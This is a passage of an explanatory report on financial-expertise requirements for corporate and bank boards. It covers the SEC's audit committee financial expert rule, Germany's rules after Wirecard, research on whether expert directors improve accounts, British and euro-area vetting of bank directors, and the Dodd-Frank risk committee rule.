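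The exchanges still require these seats, and they now let a board presume that a director who meets the SEC's test also meets the exchange's. The presumption does not apply in reverse. A listed company must therefore have a member who meets the exchange's looser standard, and must disclose whether that member, or any other, meets the SEC's stricter one. A listed company that reports having no expert is saying that no member meets the SEC's definition, not that nobody on the committee understands accounts. Only companies that file with the SEC but are not listed can lawfully have an audit committee with no financial knowledge at all, provided that they disclose this.

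### Three candidates

Suppose a medical device maker listed on Nasdaq needs a financial expert for its audit committee. Its accounts include warranty reserves, two recent acquisitions and sales in several currencies. It has three candidates, who all understand the accounting principles and know what an audit committee does.

The former auditor spent twenty years checking the accounts of publicly traded manufacturers. She qualifies under both the draft and the final rule because she audited comparable statements, tested controls and held one of the jobs the rule names. If all her clients had been private companies, she would not have qualified under the draft's main test, and the board would have had to publish its reasons for treating her experience as equivalent. The final rule drops the requirement that the clients be public companies.

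A chief executive who ran a similar company for ten years, with its finance chief reporting to him, fails the draft rule because he neither prepared nor audited accounts. Under the final rule, the result depends on how he supervised the finance chief. The SEC wrote that a chief executive "should not be presumed to qualify", and that active supervision means more than a reporting line. The supervisor must help resolve the accounting questions and have general expertise at least comparable to that of the people supervised. He probably passes if he worked through the warranty reserves with his finance chief and could defend the method, but he fails if he concentrated on factories and sales and signed what the finance department sent him.

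The venture investor has spent fifteen years analysing the accounts of young companies before buying stakes in them. The draft rule excludes her because it accepts only experience in preparing or auditing accounts. The final rule adds "analyzing or evaluating", and the SEC named venture capital as one of the industries it had in mind. She still has to show that the accounts she studied were about as complex as this company's. If most of them belonged to start-ups with one product and little revenue, the board should probably turn her down. She must also understand why internal controls exist and be able to judge whether they work, a subject investors can easily neglect.

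The broad definition makes it easier to find a real expert but also to name a doubtful one, and a chief executive's expertise is the hardest to check from outside. A chief executive who left accounting to others still satisfies Nasdaq because of the position he held. An honest board would fill the exchange's seat with him and report that it has no audit committee financial expert. But a board that prefers to avoid that admission can decide that his supervision of the finance chief was active. Shareholders will see his career in the annual report, but not how he spent his time with the finance chief, and the company does not have to list any further experience when it relies on supervision.

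### The rule in 2026

The definition has barely changed since 2003. The SEC has moved it to a different item of its regulations, but the text in force on 7 August 2026 (eCFR, *Corporate governance*) has the same five attributes, four routes and safe harbour, with slightly different wording on internal controls. Smaller companies may leave the disclosure out of their first annual report.

On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed extending that exemption to many more companies as part of a general reduction in paperwork. It would cover most companies whose publicly held shares are worth less than $2 billion. According to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes to Overhaul the Public-Company Reporting Framework and Reform Registered Offerings*, it would also cover every newly listed company, whatever its size. The share of companies entitled to lighter disclosure would rise from about 44 to about 81 percent, although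 these companies account for only about 6.5 percent of the value of publicly held shares. The effect on the expert rule would be small, because a company could omit the disclosure only from its first annual report. According to GableGotwals' *A Summary of the SECs Avalanche of Regulatory Proposals* (2026), the plan was still a proposal in September, after the comment period had ended. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), a separate plan from November, does not list the item containing the expert rule among those it would amend.

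In a February 2026 speech (*SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*), the SEC's present chairman, Paul Atkins, called disclose-or-explain rules on corporate governance, like this one, "regulation by shaming". He argued that companies adopt the favoured practice, whether or not it suits them, to avoid looking deficient. But he made an exception for rules that Congress has ordered, and a footnote cited the statute behind the financial expert rule as an example. The SEC could loosen the definition again by itself, but only Congress can remove the duty to disclose.

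### Germany after Wirecard

German law does not let companies explain why they lack a financial expert instead of appointing one. Wirecard, a payments company in the country's main share index, admitted in June 2020 that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency days later. Large German companies have a management board and a supervisory board that oversees it. Wirecard's supervisory board had no audit committee until 2019.

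Germany's Stock Corporation Act previously required listed companies, banks and insurers to have at least one supervisory board member with expertise in accounting or auditing. European Union law sets the same minimum, competence in "accounting and/or auditing", and Britain kept a similar test after leaving the EU. Since 1 July 2021, Germany's Financial Market Integrity Strengthening Act has required one member with expertise in accounting and at least one other with expertise in auditing. The Act also made an audit committee compulsory for these companies. A board whose members had all taken office before 1 July 2021 could wait to comply until it appointed someone new.

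Distinguishing accounting expertise from auditing expertise makes sense given what went wrong at Wirecard. The first helps a director judge how a company draws up its figures, and the second helps them judge how an outside auditor tested those figures. Wirecard's missing money was a bank balance, which involves no difficult accounting. An auditor normally checks such a balance by asking the bank directly. A director who knew this could have asked whether the auditor had done so, though it is uncertain whether anyone on Wirecard's board would have.

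Germany has stricter rules than the United States on whether a company must have financial experts and how many, but looser rules on who qualifies. The Act does not define expertise. Under the government's explanatory notes to an earlier reform, in force from 2009, finance chiefs, accounting staff and analysts qualified, but so did long-serving audit committee members and employee representatives who had trained in the subject while in office. Under the SEC's rule, neither past committee service alone nor knowledge gained only from courses would be enough. Some German companies could therefore fill a required seat with a director whom an American board could not properly call an expert.

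## What financial experts on audit committees have changed

After section 407 took effect, companies were quicker to name financial experts than to appoint directors with accounting or finance careers. The search firm Spencer Stuart found that 91 percent of boards in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, named a financial expert in 2004, up from 21 percent a year earlier (Governance Intelligence, *Corporate directors don their green eyeshades*, 2005). Much of that increase probably came from labelling directors who were already on the boards, because the duty to name an expert only began with financial years ending in mid-July 2003 or later. *Audit Committee Expertise* (Szerwo, 2017) gives a better measure because it looks at directors' careers. It counts members who held an accounting licence or had worked as an auditor, finance chief, chief accountant or controller. Their average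 share of an audit committee rose from 19.5 percent in 2002 to 36.7 percent in 2014.

Whether these directors made the accounts more reliable is harder to tell, since nobody outside a company sees the manipulation that a committee prevents. Researchers rely on indirect signs:

- A restatement is a company's correction of accounts it has already published.
- An irregularity is an alleged deliberate misstatement. Researchers find these in fraud cases and shareholder lawsuits.
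- Abnormal accruals are an estimate of how far managers have adjusted profits. Accruals record income and costs before the cash moves. For each industry and year, researchers estimate how accruals normally vary with a company's sales and its plant and equipment, and treat the remainder as abnormal.
- Accruals quality is a measure of how closely accruals match actual cash flows.
- A material weakness is a serious flaw in a company's controls over its accounts.

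Most studies compare companies with more experts to companies with fewer. Many also separate accounting experts, who have prepared or audited accounts themselves, from others who meet the SEC's definition, such as chief executives and investors.

### Accounting experts and the wider legal category

Investors welcomed accountants more than other experts. *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees* (DeFond, Hann and Hu, 2005) examined share prices over the three days around each of 702 audit committee appointments, all made before the Sarbanes-Oxley rules took effect. Prices rose when the new member was an accounting expert, mostly at companies that were already well governed, but did not react to other kinds of experts, whom the SEC's draft rule would have excluded and its final rule let in. *Market reaction to voluntary announcements of audit committee appointments*, which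 covers 136 announcements from 1990 to 2001, also reports a rise when new members had financial expertise. These price rises reflect what investors expected of the directors, not how the directors later performed. Prices may also have risen because appointing an accountant suggests that managers have nothing to hide.

*Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (Agrawal and Chadha, 2005) paired 159 American companies that had restated their earnings with 159 companies of similar size, in the same industries, that had not. Agrawal and Chadha counted as experts independent directors who had an accounting or financial analyst's qualification or had managed a company's finances. In the paper's 2003 draft, 33 percent of the companies that had not restated had such a director on the audit committee, against 15 percent of those that restated in 2000 or 2001. The independence of the board and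 the committee made no measurable difference to whether a company restated.

The draft estimates that, after allowing for size and past performance, a company with an expert on its audit committee is 22 percentage points less likely to restate. That effect is very large, but it refers to the probability of being the company that restated in a matched pair where one is known to have done so. Restatements are rare, so an ordinary company's risk is too low to fall by anything near 22 points.

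Krishnan and Visvanathan (2008), in *Does the SOX definition of an accounting expert matter?*, tested the legal definition on S&P 500 companies. They measured conservatism, the habit of recording likely losses sooner than likely gains. Companies with more financial expertise on the audit committee reported more conservatively, but only when the researchers counted accounting experts alone. Accounting experts made no difference at companies with weak boards.

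Carcello, Hollingsworth and colleagues (2006), in *Audit Committee Financial Expertise, Competing Corporate Governance Mechanisms, and Earnings Management*, found that abnormal accruals in 2003 were lower at companies whose designated expert had an accounting background. They were also lower where the expert was neither an accountant nor a senior business executive, but, for example, a banker or venture capitalist. Experts who were senior executives of other companies made no measurable difference. This adds to the doubt about letting chief executives qualify as financial experts because they have supervised finance staff.

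Managers can also raise profits by cutting research or advertising, which accounting rules allow and audit committees do not normally police. In the same study, companies with accounting experts did more of this, as measured by unusual cuts in discretionary spending. Some managers may have switched methods when the committee got better at reading the accounts.

Audit committees seem to work better with both accounting and finance expertise than with accounting expertise alone. In *The association between accruals quality and the characteristics of accounting experts*, Dhaliwal, Naiker and Navissi (2010) used data from after the Act and found better accruals quality at companies whose audit committees had both kinds of expert. They attribute this to the finance experts' knowledge of business and industry. Directors who had only supervised finance staff added no comparable benefit. The sample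 was small, at 770 observations.

Cohen, Hoitash and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Audit Committee Industry Expertise on Monitoring*, studied industry knowledge, which regulators had mostly left out of their definitions of financial expertise. According to Yu's *Audit Committee Financial Experts*, they found that members with both accounting and industry expertise outperformed members with accounting expertise alone. This makes sense for estimates such as an insurer's claims reserve, where a director needs to know both the accounting rules and the normal level of claims. Investors seem to value industry knowledge in directors generally. *Is Director Industry Experience Valuable?* examines 688 outside directors who joined S&P 500 boards between 2005 and 2010. Share prices rose by about 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more when the new director had experience in the company's industry.

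The advantage of accountants over other experts disappears in the largest study of the years after the Act, Szerwo's analysis of 24,163 annual observations of 4,543 companies from 2006 to 2014. Committees with more financial experts of any kind had better accruals quality and fewer material weaknesses, but no fewer restatements. Accounting experts did no better than the others on any of the three measures. Former partners of large audit firms, who surely know accounting, were not linked as a group to any of the measures either.

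| Study | Period | Measure | Accounting experts | Other financial experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeFond and colleagues | Before the Act took effect | Share price on appointment | Rise | No reaction |
| Krishnan and Visvanathan | Before the Act | Conservatism | More, except on weak boards | No link once the definition includes them |
| Carcello and colleagues | 2003 | Abnormal accruals | Lower | Lower for some; no link for senior executives |
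| Szerwo | 2006–2014 | Accruals quality, material weaknesses, restatements | Better on the first two | Better on the first two, to a similar degree |

The clearest evidence for a narrow definition therefore comes from a time when companies faced much less pressure to appoint an accountant, so those that did probably wanted one. In 2015 several people urged the SEC to tighten its definition and stop accepting supervisory experience, but Szerwo's results give little reason to expect that this change would lead to better accounts.

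### Experts with low standing

Prestigious companies were slow to appoint accountants to their audit committees, and Erkens and Bonner (2013), in *The Role of Firm Status in Appointments of Accounting Financial Experts*, think snobbery was part of the reason. They studied appointments at S&P 1500 companies between 1999 and 2008, and judged directors' status by board seats, trusteeships, social club memberships and elite education. Finance chiefs and retired audit partners ranked below other directors, and the gap was widest at large, well-connected and admired companies. Those companies were also less likely to appoint accounting experts. According to Computerwoche's *A 'Status Gap' That Weakens Audit Committees*, Erkens and Bonner complained that the SEC's broad definition of a financial expert let many companies avoid or delay such appointments. Another possible explanation is that large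 companies already have strong finance departments and feel less need for another accountant.

Low standing matters if it makes an expert easier to ignore. *Audit committee financial expertise and earnings management* (Badolato, Donelson and Ege, 2014) tested this by comparing the status of audit committee members with that of the company's chief executive and finance chief. The 2013 manuscript covers 29,074 annual observations from 2001 to 2008 and measures status by seats on public companies' boards, seats on private companies' boards, and degrees from elite universities. A committee had high relative status if it compared better with those executives than the median committee did on all three measures.

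A larger share of financial experts on the audit committee had no measurable relation to irregularities by itself, but it went with fewer irregularities where the committee also had high status. More expertise went with lower abnormal accruals by itself, and the relation was stronger when status was also high. Neither expertise nor its combination with status had any measurable relation to honest accounting errors. Badolato and colleagues expected this because their theory is about deterrence. They argue that managers hold back when they think the committee will both notice a manipulation and refuse to back down, and an honest mistake involves no such confrontation.

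The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In a typical year 2.8 percent of companies had an irregularity, and the manuscript's estimate of the risk is 0.5 percentage points lower for high-status committees. That figure is the sum of two estimates. High status by itself raised the risk by 2.1 points, and its combination with expertise lowered it by 2.6. The full sum appears to apply to a committee made up entirely of experts. Only about half the members of a typical committee were experts, and at that share the same arithmetic gives a slightly higher risk for high-status committees. The study therefore supports the claim that expertise works better when combined with high status, but it is poor evidence that high-status committees are safer in general.

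It also fits badly with the case for accountants. When Badolato and colleagues separated the types of expertise, only supervisory experience combined with status was associated with fewer irregularities; accounting and finance expertise were not. In the studies of accruals, directors with supervisory experience had seemed to add the least.

The difference may come from what each study measured. An accountant can readily notice that managers have stretched an estimate. Stopping deliberate fraud requires someone to confront a chief executive who may be lying, and a former chief executive may find that easier. Auditors also struggle to confront executives. Badolato and colleagues cite an account of Waste Management in which Arthur Andersen's auditors knew enough accounting to find numerous misstatements, but gave in when the company's executives refused to correct them.

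### Separating the expert from the company

Nearly all these results are correlations, so Romano's warning about well-run companies applies to them. A company that is willing to appoint a former auditor may also have a careful finance department, and in a simple comparison the auditor would get credit for the department's work. The bias can also make experts look less effective than they are, because a company in trouble may appoint one to fix accounting problems that someone else caused.

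Experts also choose which companies to join. *Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors* reports that directors of companies that had overstated their earnings later lost about a quarter of their seats on other boards, and that audit committee members lost more. A sensible accountant would therefore hesitate to join a company with suspicious accounts, so companies with experts would look better even if the experts did nothing after joining.

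Agrawal and Chadha considered whether good management explained their result. They found that past operating performance was essentially unrelated to having an expert, and took this as evidence against that explanation. The check is weak, because a company's profitability doesn't show whether its managers are honest.

Powerful chief executives may be part of the explanation. Bedford, Ghannam and colleagues (2023), in *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts*, studied 21,039 annual observations of American companies from 2006 to 2017. They scored each chief executive's power from formal position, shareholding, experience, prestige and social ties to the directors who nominate new board members. In an average year, 13 percent of companies appointed an accounting expert to the audit committee. Moving from a fairly weak chief executive (the 25th percentile of power)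 to a fairly strong one (the 75th) lowered that chance by about 3 percentage points, or nearly a quarter.

At companies with powerful chief executives, the accountants on the audit committee were also less likely to combine experience, high status and social distance from the chief executive, and those who did were less likely to chair the committee. Bedford and colleagues checked whether good accountants were avoiding domineering chief executives, but found that experts at these companies did not leave more often or receive higher pay. A missing expert may therefore be a sign that the chief executive dislikes scrutiny, and that chief executive may be the real cause of the poor accounts.

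One way to deal with these problems better than by comparing companies is to follow the same company before and after an appointment, which removes whatever is permanently different about it. Rich (2009), in *Audit committee accounting expertise and changes in financial reporting quality*, did this with 1,590 audit committee appointments from 2003 to 2005. Overall, reporting quality did not measurably change after an accounting expert joined. But it improved more at well-governed companies than at poorly governed ones, and it also improved at companies appointing their first accounting expert.

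Rich's result is strong evidence against the larger claims for experts, although a new director may need several years to have an effect. Rich, DeFond and colleagues, and Krishnan and Visvanathan all found that experts did more at companies that were already well governed. Carcello and colleagues instead found that good governance and an accounting expert were substitutes, and that having both reduced abnormal accruals no more than having one. If the first three studies are right, an expertise requirement helps least where the board is weakest.

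Another approach is to model the choice of expert. *Optimal versus suboptimal choices of accounting expertise on audit committees* (Bryan, Tiras and colleagues, 2013) uses a two-stage statistical model that first estimates whether a company would do best with an accounting expert or another kind of financial expert. Such models can correct for the features that lead a company to choose one or the other, but only as far as the researchers have measured those features or made the right assumptions about those they have not measured.

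Szerwo's most informative test compares former audit partners by when they first joined any public company's audit committee. All the observations come from 2006 to 2014, so every company faced the same rules. Only the partners who had started before 2002 were associated with better results on all three measures. Adding one of them to a four-person committee was associated with a drop in the predicted chance of a serious restatement from 2.1 to 1.2 percent, and of a material weakness from 2.4 to 1.4 percent. Partners who had started later showed no effect. Szerwo also found that companies with good accounts were no more likely to appoint a former partner the next year.

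Szerwo concludes that accounting expertise can still improve oversight, but that section 407 brought in experts who monitor less well. However, the early starters had more years on audit committees, and those who had presided over a scandal had often lost their seats by 2006, so the result may instead reflect an unusually good group of survivors. The statistics are also not very strong, since two of the three results reach the usual 5 percent threshold only in a one-sided test, which counts only effects in the expected direction.

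The effect of Section 407 is hard to isolate. Companies could explain why they had no financial expert instead of appointing one, so there was no group required to appoint experts that could be compared with a similar exempt group. The same Act also created a new regulator for auditors, tightened the rules on auditors' independence and required outside audits of internal controls. *Audit Committee, Corporate Governance and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act 2002* (2008), a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, describes companies' choices of governance structure after the Act as box-ticking. It finds that financial reporting improved, but gives the rules on internal controls and on auditors' other services as a more likely cause than any change in audit committees.

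### Probing or going through the motions

Financial experts seem to understand their companies better than other audit committee members do. Yu's review cites evidence that they make larger profits than other members when they buy their own company's shares, which suggests that they learn more from the same confidential papers. This doesn't show that they use their understanding to challenge managers.

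One way to look for such challenges is to see whether auditors work harder under a competent committee. *Audit Committee Competencies and Audit Effort* uses British data on audit fees, the number of significant risks the auditor examined, and how large an error had to be before the auditor treated it as important. It finds little evidence that a committee's financial expertise, its members' other directorships or their length of service affected any of these.

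Badolato and colleagues quote two interviews that give conflicting pictures of what happens in audit committee meetings. The chair of one audit committee told Beasley and colleagues, in interviews published in 2009, that detecting fraud was "totally beyond the competency of any audit committee member". The chair thought committees had to rely on their judgement of managers' integrity. In a 2007 article by Turley and Zaman, a finance director described an audit committee of strong characters who knew what was going on, and said that "no one would dream of pulling a fast one" on them. The finance director's remark is more telling because it comes from a manager whom the committee was watching, but it describes a single company.

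Directors give more consistent accounts of how audit committee members are chosen. Listing rules that the main stock exchanges adopted in November 2003 give independent directors control over nominations to the board. Yet Bedford and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which 73 percent of the directors interviewed said that chief executives influence the choice of audit committee members. In another set of interviews, from 2014, 53 percent said that chief executives have significant influence over the nomination of new directors generally. An expert who owes the seat to the chief executive has a reason to question that executive less forcefully.

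## Competence rules for bank boards after 2008

Regulators check the people whom British and euro-area banks appoint to senior posts and can reject them, which limits a chief executive's freedom to pick agreeable experts. American law leaves the choice to the bank, but requires a large bank's risk committee to include someone who has managed risk at a large financial firm. Both systems took their present form after the 2008 crisis, when governments had to rescue banks whose directors had not foreseen the losses.

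### Northern Rock, HBOS and the Walker Review

Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, raised most of its money in the financial markets. When those markets froze in August 2007, it ran short of cash, and in September its savers queued to withdraw their deposits. Its chairman, Matt Ridley, was a zoologist and science writer, and its chief executive, Adam Applegarth, had no banking qualification. The House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded in *The Run on the Rock* (2008) that the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the banks' regulator, should not have let people without relevant financial qualifications hold both posts at an important bank.

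HBOS, a much larger bank, lost heavily on property and corporate loans and needed both a takeover by Lloyds TSB and public money. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a committee of both houses, reported in April 2013 that the bank's non-executive directors had lacked the experience or expertise to identify many of the main risks. Both British inquiries named ignorance as part of the problem, which the Senate's investigators had not done after Enron. They also blamed reckless strategies and weak supervision, so neither shows that a better-qualified board would have saved the bank it examined.

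In February 2009 the prime minister asked David Walker, a senior adviser to the investment bank Morgan Stanley, to review how British banks were governed. His final report, *A review of corporate governance in UK banks and other financial industry entities* (2009), drew on more than 180 written submissions. According to City AM's *WALKER REVIEW*, its main recommendations on directors were that non-executives should receive training and that several at each of the largest banks should give the job 30 to 36 days a year. The FSA should also look at the balance of experience across the whole board, and a senior adviser with industry experience should help assess candidates.

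The Walker Review recommended that a bank's chairman have both financial industry experience and a record of leading a significant board. If a bank could not find both in one person, the review advised it to give particular weight to leadership experience, because industry experience alone was unlikely to be enough.

### Paul Flowers at the Co-operative Bank

Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister and former Bradford councillor, became chairman of the Co-operative Bank in 2010. A review of the bank's governance had ranked leadership above knowledge of finance, according to City AM's *Crystal Methodist appointed on psychometric tests*. Flowers did better on the psychometric tests than Rodney Baker-Bates, a rival with banking experience. The bank had arguably followed half of Walker's advice, because Walker had asked for proven leadership of a significant board, which a psychometric test cannot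 show. The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, noted that Flowers also lacked experience of chairing organisations.

The FSA could have objected to Paul Flowers becoming chairman of the Co-op Bank. He was already a director, so he was on its list of approved persons, and Channel 4 News (2013) reported that the law did not require another interview, but the FSA held one. A three-man panel led by Clive Adamson questioned him for 90 minutes and approved him (Moore, 2014, *Co-op Bank boss Paul Flowers was right choice at the time*). According to the BBC's *How did Flowers bloom at Co-op Bank?*, Flowers admitted he had no applicable experience in financial services. The FSA thought his political skills would help him manage a large and unwieldy board, and it then saw little difference between a chairman and any other non-executive.

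The FSA asked for two deputy chairmen to make up for Flowers's inexperience, so that the three would be competent collectively. The bank appointed Baker-Bates and David Davies, who were to supply the financial expertise and monitor Flowers.

The arrangement depended on Flowers listening to his deputies. In 2012 the board voted to buy 632 branches from Lloyds, a plan known as Project Verde. Both deputies later told MPs that Flowers and the board had ignored them, and both said they would resign after the vote. Channel 4 News had reported that neither deputy noticed anything wrong with the chairman's decisions. The deputies' willingness to resign supports their account, although they had their own reputations to defend.

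The Co-operative Bank withdrew from the purchase of the Lloyds branches in 2013 and then disclosed a £1.5 billion shortfall in its capital. Its withdrawal forced Lloyds to float the branches on the stock market as a new bank, TSB (Treasury Committee, 2014). Much of the shortfall came from property loans that the Co-operative Bank had acquired in its 2009 merger with the Britannia Building Society. A banker appointed as chair in 2010 could not have prevented those loans, but he might have discovered the losses sooner and would have had good reason to avoid a large purchase.

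In a November 2013 hearing recorded in the Treasury Committee's *Project Verde* (2013), Flowers told MPs that the bank had about £3 billion in assets. The true figure was about £47 billion. Adamson told MPs that approving Flowers had not been a mistake at the time, but added, "Today he wouldn't be approved". Andrew Bailey, who then headed the new banking regulator, said he had found Flowers pompous and without any financial background. The Herald reported that Bailey also said fellow directors regarded Flowers as effective. The bank had selected him for his ability to run meetings, and the directors could see how he ran them.

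### The Senior Managers Regime

Parliament was already replacing the system of approved persons when Flowers gave evidence. In *Changing Banking for Good*, published in June 2013, the Commission on Banking Standards complained that senior bankers escaped blame because no individual was responsible for any one decision. It recommended assigning each important responsibility to a named person. Parliament legislated for this in December 2013, and the Senior Managers Regime took effect in March 2016.

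A bank now needs approval before anyone takes up a "senior management function". These functions include the chief executive, finance chief, chief risk officer, and chairs of the board and its main committees. The bank first assesses whether the candidate is fit and proper, obtains references from past employers and checks for a criminal record. It then submits an application and a statement of the candidate's responsibilities. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, makes the decision with the consent of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and markets. The regulators may interview the candidate, and by law must decide within three months.

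Chairing the board is a separate function under this regime, so a director in Flowers's position would need fresh approval. The regime relaxed the rules for ordinary non-executives, however. Those who hold no chair or other designated post no longer need approval in advance; the bank vets them and notifies the regulators. Parliament had heard that HBOS's non-executives did not understand the bank, yet the new system concentrated on people with individual responsibilities and left the bank to judge most of their colleagues.

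### Article 91 and the European Central Bank

The European Union sets a standard for the whole board as well as for each member. Article 91 of the 2013 version of its capital requirements directive requires every member to have sufficient knowledge, skills and experience, be of good repute and devote enough time to the job. The board must also have enough collective knowledge to understand the bank's activities, "including the main risks". A lawyer who knows little about credit can therefore join a board that already has several lenders, but may be a poor choice for one full of lawyers.

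In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) decides whether to approve directors of the largest banks. The bank sends a candidate's details to the national regulator, which passes them to the ECB. Staff from both assess the candidate's experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and available time, as well as the collective suitability of the board. Under its guide to these assessments, revised in 2021, the ECB presumes that a chair has enough experience after ten years of recent, relevant work, and that other non-executive directors have enough after three. A bank can still argue for a candidate who falls short, for example on the grounds that other directors have the experience the candidate lacks.

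The ECB can also attach conditions, obligations or recommendations to an approval. The approval stands only if the bank meets the conditions. The bank must also fulfil any obligations, such as sending a new director on a course, but the person's suitability does not depend on them. Recommendations are not binding.

### How often candidates fail

The British and euro-area figures differ slightly in what they cover. The PRA reports on all senior managers, including executives, at banks and other deposit-takers, in years that run from March to February. The ECB reports on the banks it supervises directly, and in 2025 about two-thirds of its cases concerned board members with a supervisory role.

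| | PRA, 2024/25 | PRA, 2025/26 | ECB, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 611 closed | 627 closed | 1,672 notified |
| Refusals | 0 | 0 | No figure given |
| Withdrawals | 45 | 17 | 30, during in-depth assessments |
| Time taken | Median 60 days | Median 38 days | Average 113 days |

Two years without a refusal could mean that the PRA approves anyone, or that banks withdraw weak candidates before a formal refusal damages them. The ECB says that when it has serious doubts about a candidate, it may signal that it intends to refuse, and banks then tend to withdraw the application. This happened in slightly under 2 percent of its cases in 2025. In Britain, withdrawals fell from about 7 percent to 3 percent of closed cases, but some of those candidates may have withdrawn because they took another job.

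Counting outright failures also captures only part of what the vetting does. The ECB had concerns about 41 percent of the candidates it assessed in 2025, most often about their available time, experience or conflicts of interest. Only 9 percent of its decisions carried a condition, obligation or recommendation, down from 14.5 percent the year before. The ECB must have settled most of its concerns through discussion or decided they were minor, but the figures don't show which.

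Regulators cannot count the people banks never nominated because they expected a refusal. If the rules work mainly by discouraging such nominations, their largest effect does not appear in the statistics. A bank that already chose competent directors would also have few withdrawals and no refusals, so these numbers cannot show whether vetting has improved boards.

### Britain loosens its rules and the EU extends its own

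Since 2025 the British government has treated the vetting of senior managers partly as an obstacle to growth. In July 2025 the government and the two financial regulators said they aimed to halve the burden of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2026) contains the first changes, which took effect on 24 April 2026.

The most important change concerns sudden vacancies. A bank could already appoint a stand-in for up to 12 weeks without approval, but the regulators had to receive and decide any application within that time. Now the bank only has to submit a complete application within the 12 weeks, and the regulators then have up to three months to decide. An unapproved person can therefore hold a senior post for almost six months, though they must now obey the conduct rules for senior managers. Several banks and other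 respondents wanted 24 to 26 weeks just to find a candidate. The PRA refused because it expects firms to plan for succession.

The PRA also clarified that it considers a candidate's earlier approvals and experience in similar posts. One respondent warned that this could create a "closed shop", in which banks recruit only people who have already held such jobs. The PRA doubted that a brief reference to past experience would have that effect. The concern is still reasonable, because a candidate with an earlier approval is the safest choice for a bank that needs to fill a post quickly.

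Decisions have become faster too. Between March and May 2026 the PRA closed 157 cases at deposit-takers in a median of 29 days, according to its *Authorisations Performance Report 2026/27*, and only four took longer than two months. The government plans to make two months the legal limit.

A larger change needs legislation. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) proposes letting banks fill some senior posts without the regulators' advance approval. A bank would assess the candidate itself and notify the regulators, and the person would still be subject to the regime's other duties. Most respondents to the consultation supported the idea. A minority objected that appointments would lose the regulators' objectivity, and that a group's headquarters might press its bank to appoint someone unsuitable. The second objection matters most where a foreign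 parent company controls the British bank's board. In April 2026 the government had not decided which posts would lose advance approval, and left that choice to the regulators.

In the EU, by contrast, a revision of the capital requirements directive requires regulators to assess the finance chiefs and the heads of control functions, such as risk and compliance, at large banks, as well as their directors. In February 2026 the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2026) began consulting on how to apply the new requirements. It proposed common minimum contents for the three documents a large bank would submit: a questionnaire, a curriculum vitae and the bank's own assessment of the candidate. At present a regulator in one country may receive much more information than a regulator in another about the same sort of appointment.

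### The American risk expert

In section 165(h) of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress told the Federal Reserve to make large American banking groups set up a risk committee with at least one risk management expert, but it did not ask a regulator to approve bank directors. The committee requirement now applies to groups with at least $50 billion in assets, according to Chambers' *Banking Regulation 2025*.

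Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the expert on a bank's risk committee must have experience of "identifying, assessing, and managing risk exposures" at large, complex financial firms. The committee must meet at least once a quarter and review regular reports from the chief risk officer. Its chair must be an outsider who has not worked for the group in the past three years and is not a close relative of a senior executive. The Federal Reserve thus required both expertise and independence on the committee, but did not require any one member to have both.

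This rule is stricter than the one on audit committee financial experts, because a bank cannot leave the seat empty and publish an explanation instead. It is looser in other respects. It defines the expert in one sentence and does not say how large or complex the firm where the expert gained experience must have been. It also does not require the bank to name the expert publicly, so shareholders cannot easily dispute the choice. American regulators vet directors in advance only in special cases, such as when a bank is in trouble. Otherwise, they assess the expert's competence when they examine the bank.

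The wording is weaker still for foreign banks that operate in the United States and have assets of $50 billion to $100 billion. Under the text in the eCFR, risk experience can come from "large, complex firms", financial or not, and the bank itself certifies each year that its committee has a member with such experience.

### Evidence from the crisis

Two studies of the crisis seem to contradict each other about whether financial knowledge makes a bank safer. In *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence* (2009), Harald Hau and Marcel Thum examined the careers of 593 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks and scored each board on its members' education and their experience in finance and management. Boards of state-owned banks, where politicians often sat, scored much lower than those of private banks. Banks whose boards had less financial competence lost more in the crisis.

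The result is consistent with the case for expertise requirements, but the sample was small, and state ownership could explain both the weak boards and the losses. German states guaranteed the debts of their regional banks until 2005, which let the banks borrow cheaply, and several used the money to buy American mortgage securities. A more expert board might have rejected those purchases, but it would still have had to find another profitable use for the money at a bank with few natural customers.

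Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson (2014) found almost the reverse in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, a study of American banking groups. Before the crisis, groups where more of the independent directors had a background in finance took more risk, judged by both their balance sheets and their share prices, and performed slightly better. During the crisis, they performed markedly worse.

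The paper's explanation is that shareholders can gain from risks that are harmful overall. If a bank's gamble succeeds, shareholders keep the profit. If it ruins the bank, they lose only their investment, and lenders, the deposit insurer or taxpayers bear the rest of the loss. A director who understands complicated securities is better able to see opportunities to take such risks and to support managers who pursue them. On this account, the expert directors did their job competently, and the harm fell mostly on people other than the shareholders they worked for.

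The influence may also have run the other way. A bank that planned to expand into complicated products had good reason to recruit directors who understood them, and would then have taken the risks whoever sat on the board.

The two findings are compatible if knowledge mainly makes directors better at pursuing whatever aim they already have. Nobody at a German state bank gained much from its disastrous investments, and many of its directors probably did not understand them. The American directors understood the business, and their shareholders stood to gain from risk-taking. The studies also compared boards at different levels of knowledge, and replacing a politician who cannot read a balance sheet may do more good than adding a fourth banker to a board that already has three.

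Neither study tests the Dodd-Frank rule directly. The rule requires experience in managing risk, which is narrower than a career in finance, and a former chief risk officer may be more cautious than a former trader. But a bank that wants to take risks can look for an expert who agrees with it, and the rule sets no requirements for the candidate's judgement.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on March 10, 2023, when its parent group had about $212 billion in assets. The bank served technology start-ups and their investors, most of whose deposits were above the deposit insurance limit. When interest rates were low, it put much of this money into long-term securities. Rising rates then reduced their value, and depositors who heard about the losses withdrew their money within two days.

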